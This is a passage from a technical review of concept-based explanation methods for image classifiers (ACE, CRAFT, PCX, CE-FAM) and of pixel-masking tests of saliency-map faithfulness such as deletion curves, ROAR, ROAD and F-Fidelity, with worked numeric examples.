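ACE takes 50 training images of a class and cuts each one into segments three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture objects, parts and textures. This gives 7,250 segments. The network processes each segment separately, enlarged and with grey around it, and ACE records its activations $f(s)$ at one layer. The k-means algorithm then sorts the segments into 25 clusters $C_j$ with means $\mu_j$, trying to minimise

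$$\sum_{j=1}^{25} \sum_{s \in C_j} \|f(s) - \mu_j\|^2.$$

ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to each cluster's mean, which leaves at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments. It also drops clusters whose segments come from only a few images. The segments in each remaining cluster are the examples used to compute a TCAV score.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception v3 for 100 ImageNet classes. For police vans, the tyres and the police logo mattered but the asphalt did not. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They checked 50 training images of the class and found a jersey in 48. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. Some concepts are whole objects, so removing five can erase most of what is recognisable in a picture. They compared the result with removing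 concepts in random order, but removing equal areas at random would be a stricter comparison.

They also pasted segments of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these collages as intended, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Its classification of those classes, including zebras, therefore depended little on how the parts were arranged, which a heat map of an intact zebra could not have shown.

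Fel and colleagues object that each segment can belong to only one cluster, even though it may show two things, such as a piece of sail and the sky behind it. They add that the grey filling may distort the activations, and that discarding so many outliers may lose information. In experiments by Lam and colleagues, ACE's concepts also generalised poorly to new photographs.

### Splitting activations into concepts that add up

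Fel and colleagues' own method, CRAFT, lets one patch contain several concepts. It starts with images that the network assigns to the class, whatever their true labels, because a selection of correct answers would hide the network's mistakes. Instead of cutting out segments, it takes rectangular crops, which are a familiar kind of input for networks trained on randomly cropped pictures. The crops' pooled activations form a table $A$ with one row per crop and one column per channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones:

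$$\min_{U \ge 0,\ W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A - U W^T\|_F^2.$$

The expression is half the sum of squared errors. Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ lists how much of every concept a crop contains. Suppose "saw blade" is $(2, 0, 1)$ and "tree trunk" is $(0, 1, 1)$. A crop with three units of blade and one of trunk has activations $(6, 1, 4)$. Because no entry is negative, concepts cannot cancel each other. For "chain saw", Fel and colleagues found six concepts that seem to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

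Late layers tend to merge different things that belong to the same class, which can make a concept hard to interpret. In that case, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer, which may split the concept into clearer ones.

To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept $i$ by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network to get a score $Y$. The total Sobol index of the concept is

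$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the other multipliers. It is the share of the score's variance that remains, on average, when only concept $i$ can vary. If $Y = 2M_1 + M_2$, the two terms have variances of 4/12 and 1/12, and the indices are 0.8 and 0.2.

Unlike a gradient, this index detects an effect that has levelled off, because some of the random multipliers are small enough to lower the score. But like a single saliency map, it can't distinguish $\max(M_1, M_2)$ from $\min(M_1, M_2)$, because it gives each concept 0.6 in both cases.

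Fel and colleagues compared the Sobol ranking with TCAV's by removing concepts in order of importance and by adding them back. On more than 100,000 images, the score changed faster with the Sobol ranking. The test is biased towards that ranking because it changes the amounts of the concepts, and the Sobol index is calculated from such changes.

CRAFT also shows where each concept appears in an image. For a new image with activations $g(x)$, it finds the concept amounts $u \ge 0$ that minimise $\frac{1}{2}\|g(x) - uW^T\|^2$. Because of the constraint $u \ge 0$, no single formula gives $u$, but $u$ depends linearly on the activations as long as the same amounts stay at zero. Fel and colleagues calculate the slope from the conditions that the best $u$ must satisfy. The backward pass can then continue from a concept to the pixels, which gives one heat map for the saw blade and another for the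 trunk.

A sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on another network's activations, produces a similar decomposition. It turns the activations $a$ into a list of features $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ea + b)$, rebuilds the activations as $Dz$, and learns $E$, $b$ and $D$ by minimising

$$\|a - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i,$$

with each column of $D$ held to length one. The columns of $D$ correspond to CRAFT's concepts. There are usually many more features than channels, but the second term keeps most of them at zero for any given image. A description of one picture can therefore be short even if the full list of features has thousands of entries.

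### Relevance for each concept

Concept relevance propagation uses LRP to give each concept its own relevance and its own heat map. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, use it with single channels as concepts. If $R_{iuv}$ is the relevance that reaches the cell at position $(u, v)$ of channel $i$, the relevance of the concept is

$$\nu_i = \sum_{u,v} R_{iuv}.$$

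To locate the concept, the method keeps that channel's relevance, sets the relevance of the layer's other channels to zero and continues the backward pass to the pixels. LRP passes relevance back in fixed proportions, so the heat maps of all the channels add up to the ordinary LRP map. For a ship, the ordinary map might show one bright area over the sails, which the channel maps would divide between a channel for triangles and a channel for white cloth.

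The method shows what a channel responds to by displaying the parts of other images in which the channel was most relevant. These images can differ from the ones in which it was most active. For example, a channel for fences may be strongly active in a picture of a wolf without contributing to the "wolf" score.

### Prototypes as typical ways of reaching a class

With one relevance per concept, a photograph becomes a short description of how the network classified it. Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), the method that Dreyer and colleagues propose, summarises these descriptions for a whole class. It computes the relevances for every training image of the class and divides each list by the sum of its absolute values, so that images with high and low scores are comparable. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to the lists:

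$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\ \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k).$$

Each term is a Gaussian with centre $\mu_i^k$, covariance $\Sigma_i^k$ and weight $\lambda_i^k$, and the weights sum to one. The centre is the prototype, a typical way the network arrives at the class. A reader sees the prototype as a list of its most relevant concepts, together with the training images closest to the centre.

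The log-likelihood $\log p^k(\nu)$ measures how typical a new prediction with relevances $\nu$ is, and the difference $\nu - \mu_i^k$ shows what is unusual about it. In one photograph of a flamingo, the network relied more than usual on water and less than usual on the colour red. The closest prototype represented flamingos standing in water.

The mixture matters when a class has several strategies. Suppose that water has a relevance of around 0.10 in 70% of flamingo pictures and around 0.40 in the other 30%, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. A single Gaussian fitted to all of them has a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.146. The two models assign these densities to new pictures:

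| Relevance of water | Single Gaussian | Mixture of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.26 | 5.59 |
| 0.25 | 2.51 | 0.09 |
| 0.40 | 0.97 | 2.39 |

A picture at 0.25 resembles hardly any of the training pictures, but the single Gaussian gives it a higher density than a picture at 0.10, whereas the mixture gives it a low density. The single Gaussian's mean of 0.19 describes neither group, and averaging saliency maps has the same problem.

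Dreyer and colleagues used the prototypes to look for faults in ImageNet and in networks trained on it. They found tigers in the class "tiger cat", buses in "passenger car" (meant for railway carriages), and butterflies called leopard lacewings in "lacewing". The most characteristic concept of the main prototype for "carton" was a watermark in Chinese characters. Cartons with cats inside formed a separate group, which got its own prototype when the researchers allowed more of them.

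The watermark example shows an advantage of PCX over SpRAy, which can miss a shortcut that the network uses on every image of a class. A PCX prototype lists the concepts even if the class has only one cluster, so a person can still notice the watermark. But the likelihood would not reveal the shortcut, because PCX would score cartons with the watermark as typical and might score those without it as unusual.

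### How Dreyer and colleagues tested the prototypes

The evaluation of PCX used 20 ImageNet classes and three CNNs of the 2010s, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, and compared relevances with plain activations as input. Each table cell gives the results for the three networks in that order, averaged over layers. Higher values are better.

| Measure | LRP relevances | Average activations |
|---|---|---|
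| Faithfulness | 12.2 / 14.2 / 7.4 | 11.1 / 13.1 / 5.9 |
| Stability | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 98.7 / 98.8 / 92.8 |
| Sparseness | 37.1 / 36.6 / 37.0 | 11.4 / 12.2 / 24.0 |
| Images matched to the right group (%) | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 24.8 / 41.6 / 36.1 |
| Detection of outliers | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 | 55.8 / 60.8 / 60.2 |

To test faithfulness, they set the most relevant concepts of the nearest prototype to zero, one after another, and measured how far the class score fell. Relevances did only slightly better than activations. To test stability, they refitted five prototypes on different subsets of the data and compared the results. Activations scored higher on two of the three networks, but partly for a trivial reason. As the low sparseness shows, their prototypes spread the weight almost evenly over the channels, which makes any two of them similar.

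The matching test used groups of eight related species, such as eight kinds of cat, as stand-ins for strategies. Dreyer and colleagues fitted prototypes to them and counted how often a new image was closest to a prototype of its own species. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The outlier test measured how well the prototypes could be used to distinguish these species from five others in the same family.

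Relevances may have done much better than activations in both tests partly because of how the tests work. Relevances depend on which class score is being explained. Suppose a picture of a lion and one of a tiger both have the activations $(2, 2)$, and the last layer's weights are $(1, 0)$ for "lion" and $(0, 1)$ for "tiger". Explaining each picture with the score of its own species gives the relevances $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, which separate the pictures perfectly although the activations are identical. If Dreyer and colleagues explained the pictures this way, as PCX normally does, relevances had an advantage over activations. That advantage would disappear in real use, where the strategies to be separated belong to one class and share its score.

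The researcher must choose the number of prototypes by hand. Dreyer and colleagues often show eight per class, and leave automatic selection to future work. Adding prototypes improved matching, outlier detection and sparseness, but made the prototypes less stable. Faithfulness didn't change significantly when it was measured by removing all concepts in turn, but it rose when only the top 10% were removed. For "fireboat", a single prototype showed boats spraying water, while using more prototypes separated these from boats that were not spraying. The likelihood of the training images can't show how many prototypes to use, because it tends to rise with each one added. The likelihood of images held out of the fit would be a fairer test.

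Dreyer and colleagues also tested whether a low likelihood identifies pictures unrelated to the training data. The next table gives the chance, in percent, that a method rates a random unrelated picture as more unusual than a random ordinary one. The energy method combines all the class scores into one number, and the last column uses the highest softmax probability.

| Networks trained on | PCX likelihood | Distance to prototype | Energy | Softmax |
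|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (birds) | 98.0 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.2 | 80.9 | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| ImageNet | 99.1 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 95.9 |

PCX was best for the birds, while the energy method was slightly better on the other two datasets. The energy method's low figure for birds is mostly due to EfficientNet-B0. On the other two networks it averaged 95.7%, compared with 98.5% for PCX.

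The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, so the spread $\Sigma$ of a single prototype has 131,328 distinct entries, but CUB-200 has only about 30 training images per class. The Gaussian formula requires the inverse of $\Sigma$, and a matrix estimated from 30 points in 512 dimensions has no inverse unless one adds something to it. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with few images. It is therefore surprising that the Gaussian formula did slightly better on the birds than Euclidean distance to the prototype, which avoids the problem.

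An advantage over the energy method is that the concepts show why a failure occurred. One unrelated, blurry picture passed as an ordinary "Windsor tie" because blur was a relevant concept in a prototype of that class. Many training pictures of ties are low-resolution, and the network had learned to treat blur as evidence for the class.

### Who supplies the names

Dreyer and colleagues named one channel "blur", but another person might have called it "smooth grey areas". Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe ACE's concepts in one word. On average, 56% gave the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people answered "human" or "person" and 8 answered "face" or "head". A reader who is told that the concept is "person" rather than "face" will expect the network to respond to a person seen from behind.

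Naming a concept in advance, as in TCAV, doesn't determine what its vector represents either. Kim and colleagues made a vector for "CEO" from pictures of executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, and the top three showed pinstripes. A concept vector represents whatever its examples have in common, so this one evidently represented suits as well as the people wearing them.

Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, take the names from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions that places a picture and a fitting text close together. They train a small extra network $h$ to convert the classifier's pooled feature maps $z$ into CLIP's representation of the same picture. The score of a concept with the text $t$ is then

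$$S^t = h(z) \cdot E_{\text{text}}(t),$$

where $E_{\text{text}}$ is CLIP's text encoder. Any word can serve as a concept, and nobody has to collect examples of it. To locate the concept, CE-FAM applies Grad-CAM to $S^t$ instead of the class score. To measure its contribution, it masks up to 20 of the channels that matter most for $S^t$, one at a time, and records how far the class probability falls.

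Kuroki and Yamasaki compared the regions with hand-drawn masks, on a scale where 0 is a random region and 1 is a perfect one. They counted a region as a hit above 0.5. The comparison methods, CLIP-Dissect and WWW, link each concept to single channels. These are the hit rates for a ResNet50 when each method could offer only its best guess:

| Concepts | CE-FAM | CLIP-Dissect | WWW |
|---|---|---|---|
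| Objects, parts, colours and materials | 14.9% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet objects only | 74.4% | 66.2% | 67.4% |

CE-FAM leads in both rows, but in the first it misses about 85% of the time. It was particularly weak on colours, with a hit rate of 11.4% even when the evaluation used the best of its four leading guesses, against 27.0% for CLIP-Dissect. Kuroki and Yamasaki note that CLIP tends to respond to whatever is prominent in a picture and struggles with finer concepts. So although CLIP names concepts more consistently than people do, its names can still be wrong.

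Some uses of concepts don't need names. With PCX, a user can detect an unusual prediction and identify the channels that make it unusual before anyone has named them. A name can also be tested. If a channel named "blur" does respond to blur, blurring sharp pictures of ties should raise its relevance.

### Present in the features, but not necessarily used

A linear classifier can often find a concept in a network's features even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose one channel responds to stripes and another to grass, and the "zebra" score depends only on stripes, so its gradient is $(1, 0)$. An accurate grass classifier is easy to train, but its vector is $(0, 1)$, so the "zebra" score has zero sensitivity to grass. TCAV therefore measures a concept's effect on the class score rather than the accuracy of the concept classifier.

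The protection fails if, for example, many of the pictures of grass also contain zebras. The vector may then be $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, which makes the sensitivity 0.6 for every image and gives grass a TCAV score of 1, although the network doesn't use grass. Repeating the training with other random pictures doesn't help, because the problem is in the pictures of grass. Relative TCAV, a partial remedy from Kim and colleagues, replaces the random pictures with examples of a related concept. Comparing zebras on grass with zebras on sand would remove the stripes from the vector, because both sets contain them.

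The extra network in CE-FAM raises the same doubt, since it is trained to imitate CLIP, not to explain the classifier. Masking channels and measuring the change in the class score partly addresses this, but a channel is usually shared by several concepts. If "fish" and "scales" depend on the same 20 channels in the same order, they receive identical contributions, even if the classifier would give the same answer for a fish without visible scales. Kuroki and Yamasaki acknowledge that there are no known correct contributions to compare theirs with.

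The CE-FAM paper tests one explanation by editing the picture. A ResNet50 had classified an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch, and CE-FAM gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting". When the yellow areas were masked, the network gave the right answer. This is better evidence than the contribution itself, though masking an area removes its shape and texture along with its colour. Recolouring the area would test the concept more precisely.

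### Concepts that change with the settings

ACE's clusters depend on the layer, the segmentation and the choice of 25 clusters. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three separate concepts with similar scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network distinguishes the three or the method should have merged them. With fewer clusters, the three might have appeared as one concept.

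CRAFT's factorisation has several solutions even with fixed settings. For example, if two crops have the activations $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, one exact solution uses the concepts $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and each crop contains some of both. Another uses $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ as the concepts, so each crop contains only one. If the network's class score depends only on the first channel, the second concept has no importance in the first solution, but both concepts matter in the second. Sparse autoencoders have this problem too, since different starting weights can lead to different features that reconstruct the activations about equally well.

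Some of this variation is harmless, since "fireboat" and "fireboat spraying water" can both be correct descriptions at different levels of detail. It becomes a problem when a concept is important under one setting and irrelevant under another. A researcher can look for such cases by fitting the concepts several times, matching each concept to its closest counterpart in the other runs, and reporting only the concepts that recur.

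Dreyer and colleagues' stability test does this for prototypes. With LRP relevances, the matched prototypes had an average similarity of 91% to 96%. But all the fits used the same trained network, so the result doesn't show whether a second network, trained from different starting weights, would learn the same strategies. The two networks' lists of relevances couldn't be compared directly, because channel 5 of one network has no relation to channel 5 of the other. One would have to run both networks on the same photographs and match the concepts or prototypes that respond to the same ones.

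## Testing explanations by masking pixels

A concept or prototype can recur in every run and still have little effect on the class score. To test whether a network relies on the pixels an explanation marks, researchers can mask them and run the network again. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should change more than when they mask an equally large area elsewhere in the image.

### Deletion and insertion curves

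*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) turned this idea into two widely used scores, deletion and insertion. For deletion, the tester removes pixels from the original picture, most salient first, and plots the class probability against the share removed. A good map makes the probability fall early, so the area under the curve is small. For insertion, the tester starts with a blank or blurred picture and adds the most salient pixels first. A good map then raises the probability early, which gives a large area.

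Suppose a network gives a picture of a ship these probabilities of "ship":

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most salient first | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| In random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

With straight lines between the five points, the area under the first curve is

$$0.25\left(\frac{0.90 + 0.02}{2} + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10\right) = 0.315.$$

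The random order gives an area of 0.54, so the map's area of 0.315 is better than chance by 0.225. The comparison is necessary because some networks' confidence falls quickly whichever pixels are masked.

Neither score depends on which parts of an image people think the network should use. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. Comparing a map with a hand-drawn box around the car would penalise the map for marking the road, even if the network uses the road.

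Scores from different papers are hard to compare. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), some studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Stopping at 50% in the example would give an average height of 0.525 instead of 0.315.

The two areas also favour different kinds of map. Deletion tests the network mostly on pictures close to the original, and insertion on pictures close to the blank one. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that a spread-out map does well on insertion because it soon adds useful secondary details, while a sharper map does better on deletion. The ImageNet scores in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) include an example. XRAI, which rates whole regions, did better than a version of LRP on insertion, scoring 0.40 against 0.28. LRP did better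 on deletion, where lower is better, scoring 0.014 against 0.086. Some studies, including *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), subtract the deletion area from the insertion area. That would put XRAI ahead, by 0.314 to 0.266, and hide LRP's better deletion score.

### Pictures the network has never seen

The score of a masked picture may fall because the picture is unlike the training data, not because the network has lost evidence.

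In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures masked in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there, but the original network could not use it.

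Masking can also add false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background might look like a balloon, so they started their insertion tests from a blurred picture. For deletion, they masked pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

Other reasonable choices can change which saliency method ranks first. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings by deletion and insertion are highly sensitive to the fill. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, found that rankings changed with the fill, with the choice between deletion and insertion, and with how much of the curve counted. Grad-CAM did best over the whole deletion curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout, a method for transformers (networks that compare image patches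 with one another), did better when only the most salient regions counted.

*Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred fills. This makes the result less dependent on any one fill, but all three produce unnatural images. With a transformer, though not a standard CNN, the tester can instead make the model ignore the masked patches. The breast MRI study found that this showed clearer differences between the methods.

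### Retraining on masked pictures

Hooker and colleagues dealt with the strangeness of masked pictures by training new networks on them. In their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), they computed a saliency map for every training and test picture and replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then trained five ResNet-50 networks from scratch on each version of the dataset. They rated a saliency method higher if accuracy fell faster as they replaced more pixels.

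The first test of the idea used artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, even in the order given by this ranking, which made the ranking look good. Accuracy stayed level with retraining until all 12 useless features had been removed.

They then applied ROAR to ImageNet and to collections of bird and food photographs. The input gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than an edge detector or a random choice of pixels, and often did worse than the random choice. SmoothGrad did not help, but two of its variants did far better than chance: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

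Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a retrained network is a different network. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network too. This argument is weaker when accuracy does not drop. Suppose every horse picture has a tag in the corner, and the original network recognises horses only by the tag. A faithful map marks the tag. Once the tag is removed, the new network learns to recognise the animal and its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the faithful map a bad score.

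*GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR measures how well a method finds the key features of a dataset rather than those of a particular network. For someone looking for shortcuts, these two sets of features may be very different.

### Holes that give the answer away

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that the position of the missing pixels can itself reveal the class. For example, in a task where the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right, masking the pixels highlighted by a perfect map removes the object. A network retrained on the masked images can still classify them correctly from the position of the hole.

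Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 only on the black-and-white masks showing which pixels each method would remove. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one variant of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures. So a saliency method may have found the right pixels even if accuracy stays high in ROAR.

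Their remedy is to make the holes hard to detect by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new value is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve a system of linear equations to find all the values at once. They then add a little random noise to keep a network from recognising the averages.

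Rong and colleagues compared the rankings of eight saliency methods under different versions of the test. A correlation of 1 between two rankings means they are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Noisy averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important pixels first, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
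| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD (RemOve And Debias) omits retraining because retraining made little difference to the rankings with the new fill. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR. ROAD also tests the original network, which avoids the main objection to ROAR.

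ROAD's results are more consistent, but this doesn't show that they are right, because a test can give the same wrong ranking every time. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps. In ROAD, one reason may be that removed pixels are filled in from their neighbours. If a map's top pixels are scattered like the dark squares of a chessboard, the neighbours restore most of what the test removes. But a blurry map's top pixels form a solid block, and the pixels around its edge can't restore what was inside.

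### Training with random holes

Researchers can also train a network to handle masked pixels whose positions are unrelated to the class or the explanation. This requires only one extra round of training, and they can then use the same network to test every saliency method.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the network on images with random parts removed, up to a fixed share of the image. The test then removes a random selection of the pixels that the explanation marks as important, without exceeding that share. For example, if an image has 100 patches, the limit is 10%, and the explanation marks 40 patches, a tester who wanted to remove half of the marked patches (20) would remove only 10.

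Zheng and colleagues checked the test on maps that they had designed to have a known order of faithfulness. They added increasing amounts of random noise to copies of one saliency map, assuming that more noise makes a map less faithful. The table shows how well each test recovered this order for a ResNet by removing important pixels, where 1 is the correct order and −1 is the exact reverse. Partial removal removes a random selection of the important pixels, as F-Fidelity does, but without the fine-tuning.

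| Pictures and original map | Full removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked Grad-CAM maps in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order, rating the noisiest ones best. F-Fidelity did best overall, but most of its improvement came from removing fewer pixels, and the fine-tuning made a visible difference in only one row. All four tests recovered the order perfectly when they kept the important pixels and removed others. Telling a map from noisy copies of itself is easier than comparing two different saliency methods.

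Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, remove even less. They divide each ImageNet picture into 16 patches and delete one at a time, after fine-tuning the network on a mix of intact pictures and pictures missing one random patch. They then compare two rankings of the patches, one by total saliency and one by how far the class score falls when that patch is deleted.

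Suppose four patches have saliencies of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and deleting them lowers the score by 2.0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The two rankings differ only in the order of the middle patches, so their rank correlation is 0.8.

Fine-tuning hardly changed a ResNet-50's accuracy on intact pictures (76.12% before, 76.92% after), but it raised accuracy from 41.94% to 53.97% when each picture lacked its most important patch. Some of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from its unfamiliarity with pictures that have a missing patch. The fine-tuned network's probabilities for the correct class differed from the original's by only 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16.

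The ranking covered 23 saliency methods and self-explaining networks. A version of integrated gradients did best among the methods that work with any network, but its average correlation on the ResNet-50 was only 0.25. BagNet-33, a network with built-in explanations, reached 0.797. The test suits BagNet-33 unusually well because the network adds up separate evidence from small patches, so deleting one patch removes roughly that patch's contribution.

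The ranking of methods changed little when the test was varied. Its correlation was at least 0.96 with the rankings from two other fills, and at least 0.90 with those from 4 or 64 patches instead of 16. However, the test misses combinations. Like editing one named part at a time, it doesn't detect the role of a wheelhouse when the sails alone would be enough for the classification.

### How far the tests agree

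Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, asked whether such tests rank saliency methods in the same order from one picture to the next. They used a small CNN trained on CIFAR-10, four saliency methods and an edge detector. Their measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the pictures' rankings and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. Without the edge detector, which was easy to rank, it was 0.37.

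The ranking of methods reversed when the order of removal changed. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input and SHAP (which divides the score among the pixels) did best. When the least relevant were removed first, the edge detector and a relative of LRP did best, even though the edge detector does not use the network. Tomsett and colleagues explain that the edge detector gives low relevance to large areas of even colour, and replacing these with the average colour destroys little information.

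When a saliency method's map for a picture did well in one test, it often did not do well in another. Tomsett and colleagues measured how far the score fell under each order of removal. With a good map, removing relevant pixels causes a large fall and removing irrelevant ones a small fall, so if the two tests agreed, the two falls would be negatively correlated across pictures. The correlations were positive for every method, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. One likely reason is that some predictions are so fragile that the score falls sharply whichever pixels are removed, in which case the fall depends more on the picture than on the map.

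Later work still uses the same measure. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) combines it with correlations between the tests to find which tests are redundant. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes changes to how the network is trained that should make the rankings more consistent.

Three popular saliency methods show how much the choice of test matters:

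| Test | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR on ImageNet (Hooker and colleagues) | no better than chance | no better than chance | – |
| ROAD on CIFAR-10 (Rong and colleagues) | second of four variants | first of four variants | – |
| Single patches on ImageNet (Hesse and colleagues) | best general method | makes maps worse | among the best of its family |
| Deletion on breast scans (*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*) | – | – | best overall |

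Grad-CAM also did well in two smaller ROAR tests on CIFAR-10, in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). Integrated gradients did poorly in both. Grad-CAM's good results are therefore more consistent across several tests and datasets than those of the other two. But its maps are smooth, and in the second study, smoothing the proposed method's maps raised their ROAR result to Grad-CAM's level. Part of Grad-CAM's success may come from the tests' bias towards blurry maps.

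An average over many pictures can be reliable even when agreement on single pictures is poor. If one explanation beats another on 55% of pictures, a single picture is hardly better evidence than a coin toss, but a lead of 550 to 450 over 1,000 pictures would be very unlikely by chance. Averaging does not remove a bias that the individual results share, and the same is true of averaging saliency maps.

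### Testing an explanation of a whole class

A class-level explanation is meant to apply to pictures that weren't used to build it, so the test should use unseen pictures. Lam and colleagues masked 1,000 unseen images per dataset and measured Average Drop and Average Increase. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) takes another useful approach, averaging the relevance maps of each group of participants, masking the brain recordings according to the group's average and comparing the results with random masks. A single average mask won't work for photographs, because the explanation must first locate the hull or the tag in each new picture.

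A full test could combine these elements as follows:

1. Divide the pictures into two sets, with all pictures of the same person or scene in one set. Build the explanation on the first set and then leave it unchanged.
2. For each picture in the second set, let the explanation choose a strategy, such as "wheelhouse" or "sails", and mark the region it considers important. This must happen before any masking.
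3. Mask the region and record how far the class score falls. Do the same for many random regions of the same size and shape in the same picture, and for an equal number of top pixels from the picture's own saliency map.
4. Report the results separately for each strategy, and include the pictures to which no strategy applies.

The tester should first train the network to handle images with random holes, or else use a fill like ROAD's and repeat the test with at least one other fill. Some of the random regions used for comparison should lie on the object. Otherwise, in a picture of a ship, an explanation that only locates the ship would beat regions of sea and sky without identifying which part of the ship matters.

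Write $D_{\text{class}}$, $D_{\text{random}}$ and $D_{\text{own}}$ for the average falls from the three kinds of mask. The share of the individual map's advantage that the class-level explanation retains is

$$r = \frac{D_{\text{class}} - D_{\text{random}}}{D_{\text{own}} - D_{\text{random}}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the shared explanation does as well as the picture's own map, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The ratio can exceed 1 because a single map can be noisy. It is useful only if the individual maps clearly beat the random regions.

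Suppose the test uses 100 unseen ships:

| Strategy | Pictures | Class-level explanation | Random regions | Own map | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelhouse | 70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Sails | 20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Bow | 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.45 | −0.06 |
| All ships | 100 | 0.438 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

The results in the bottom row look good, but the explanation fails completely for the ship images it assigns to the bow. The saliency maps for those individual images do mark important pixels, so either the bow is the wrong cue or the explanation marks it in the wrong place.

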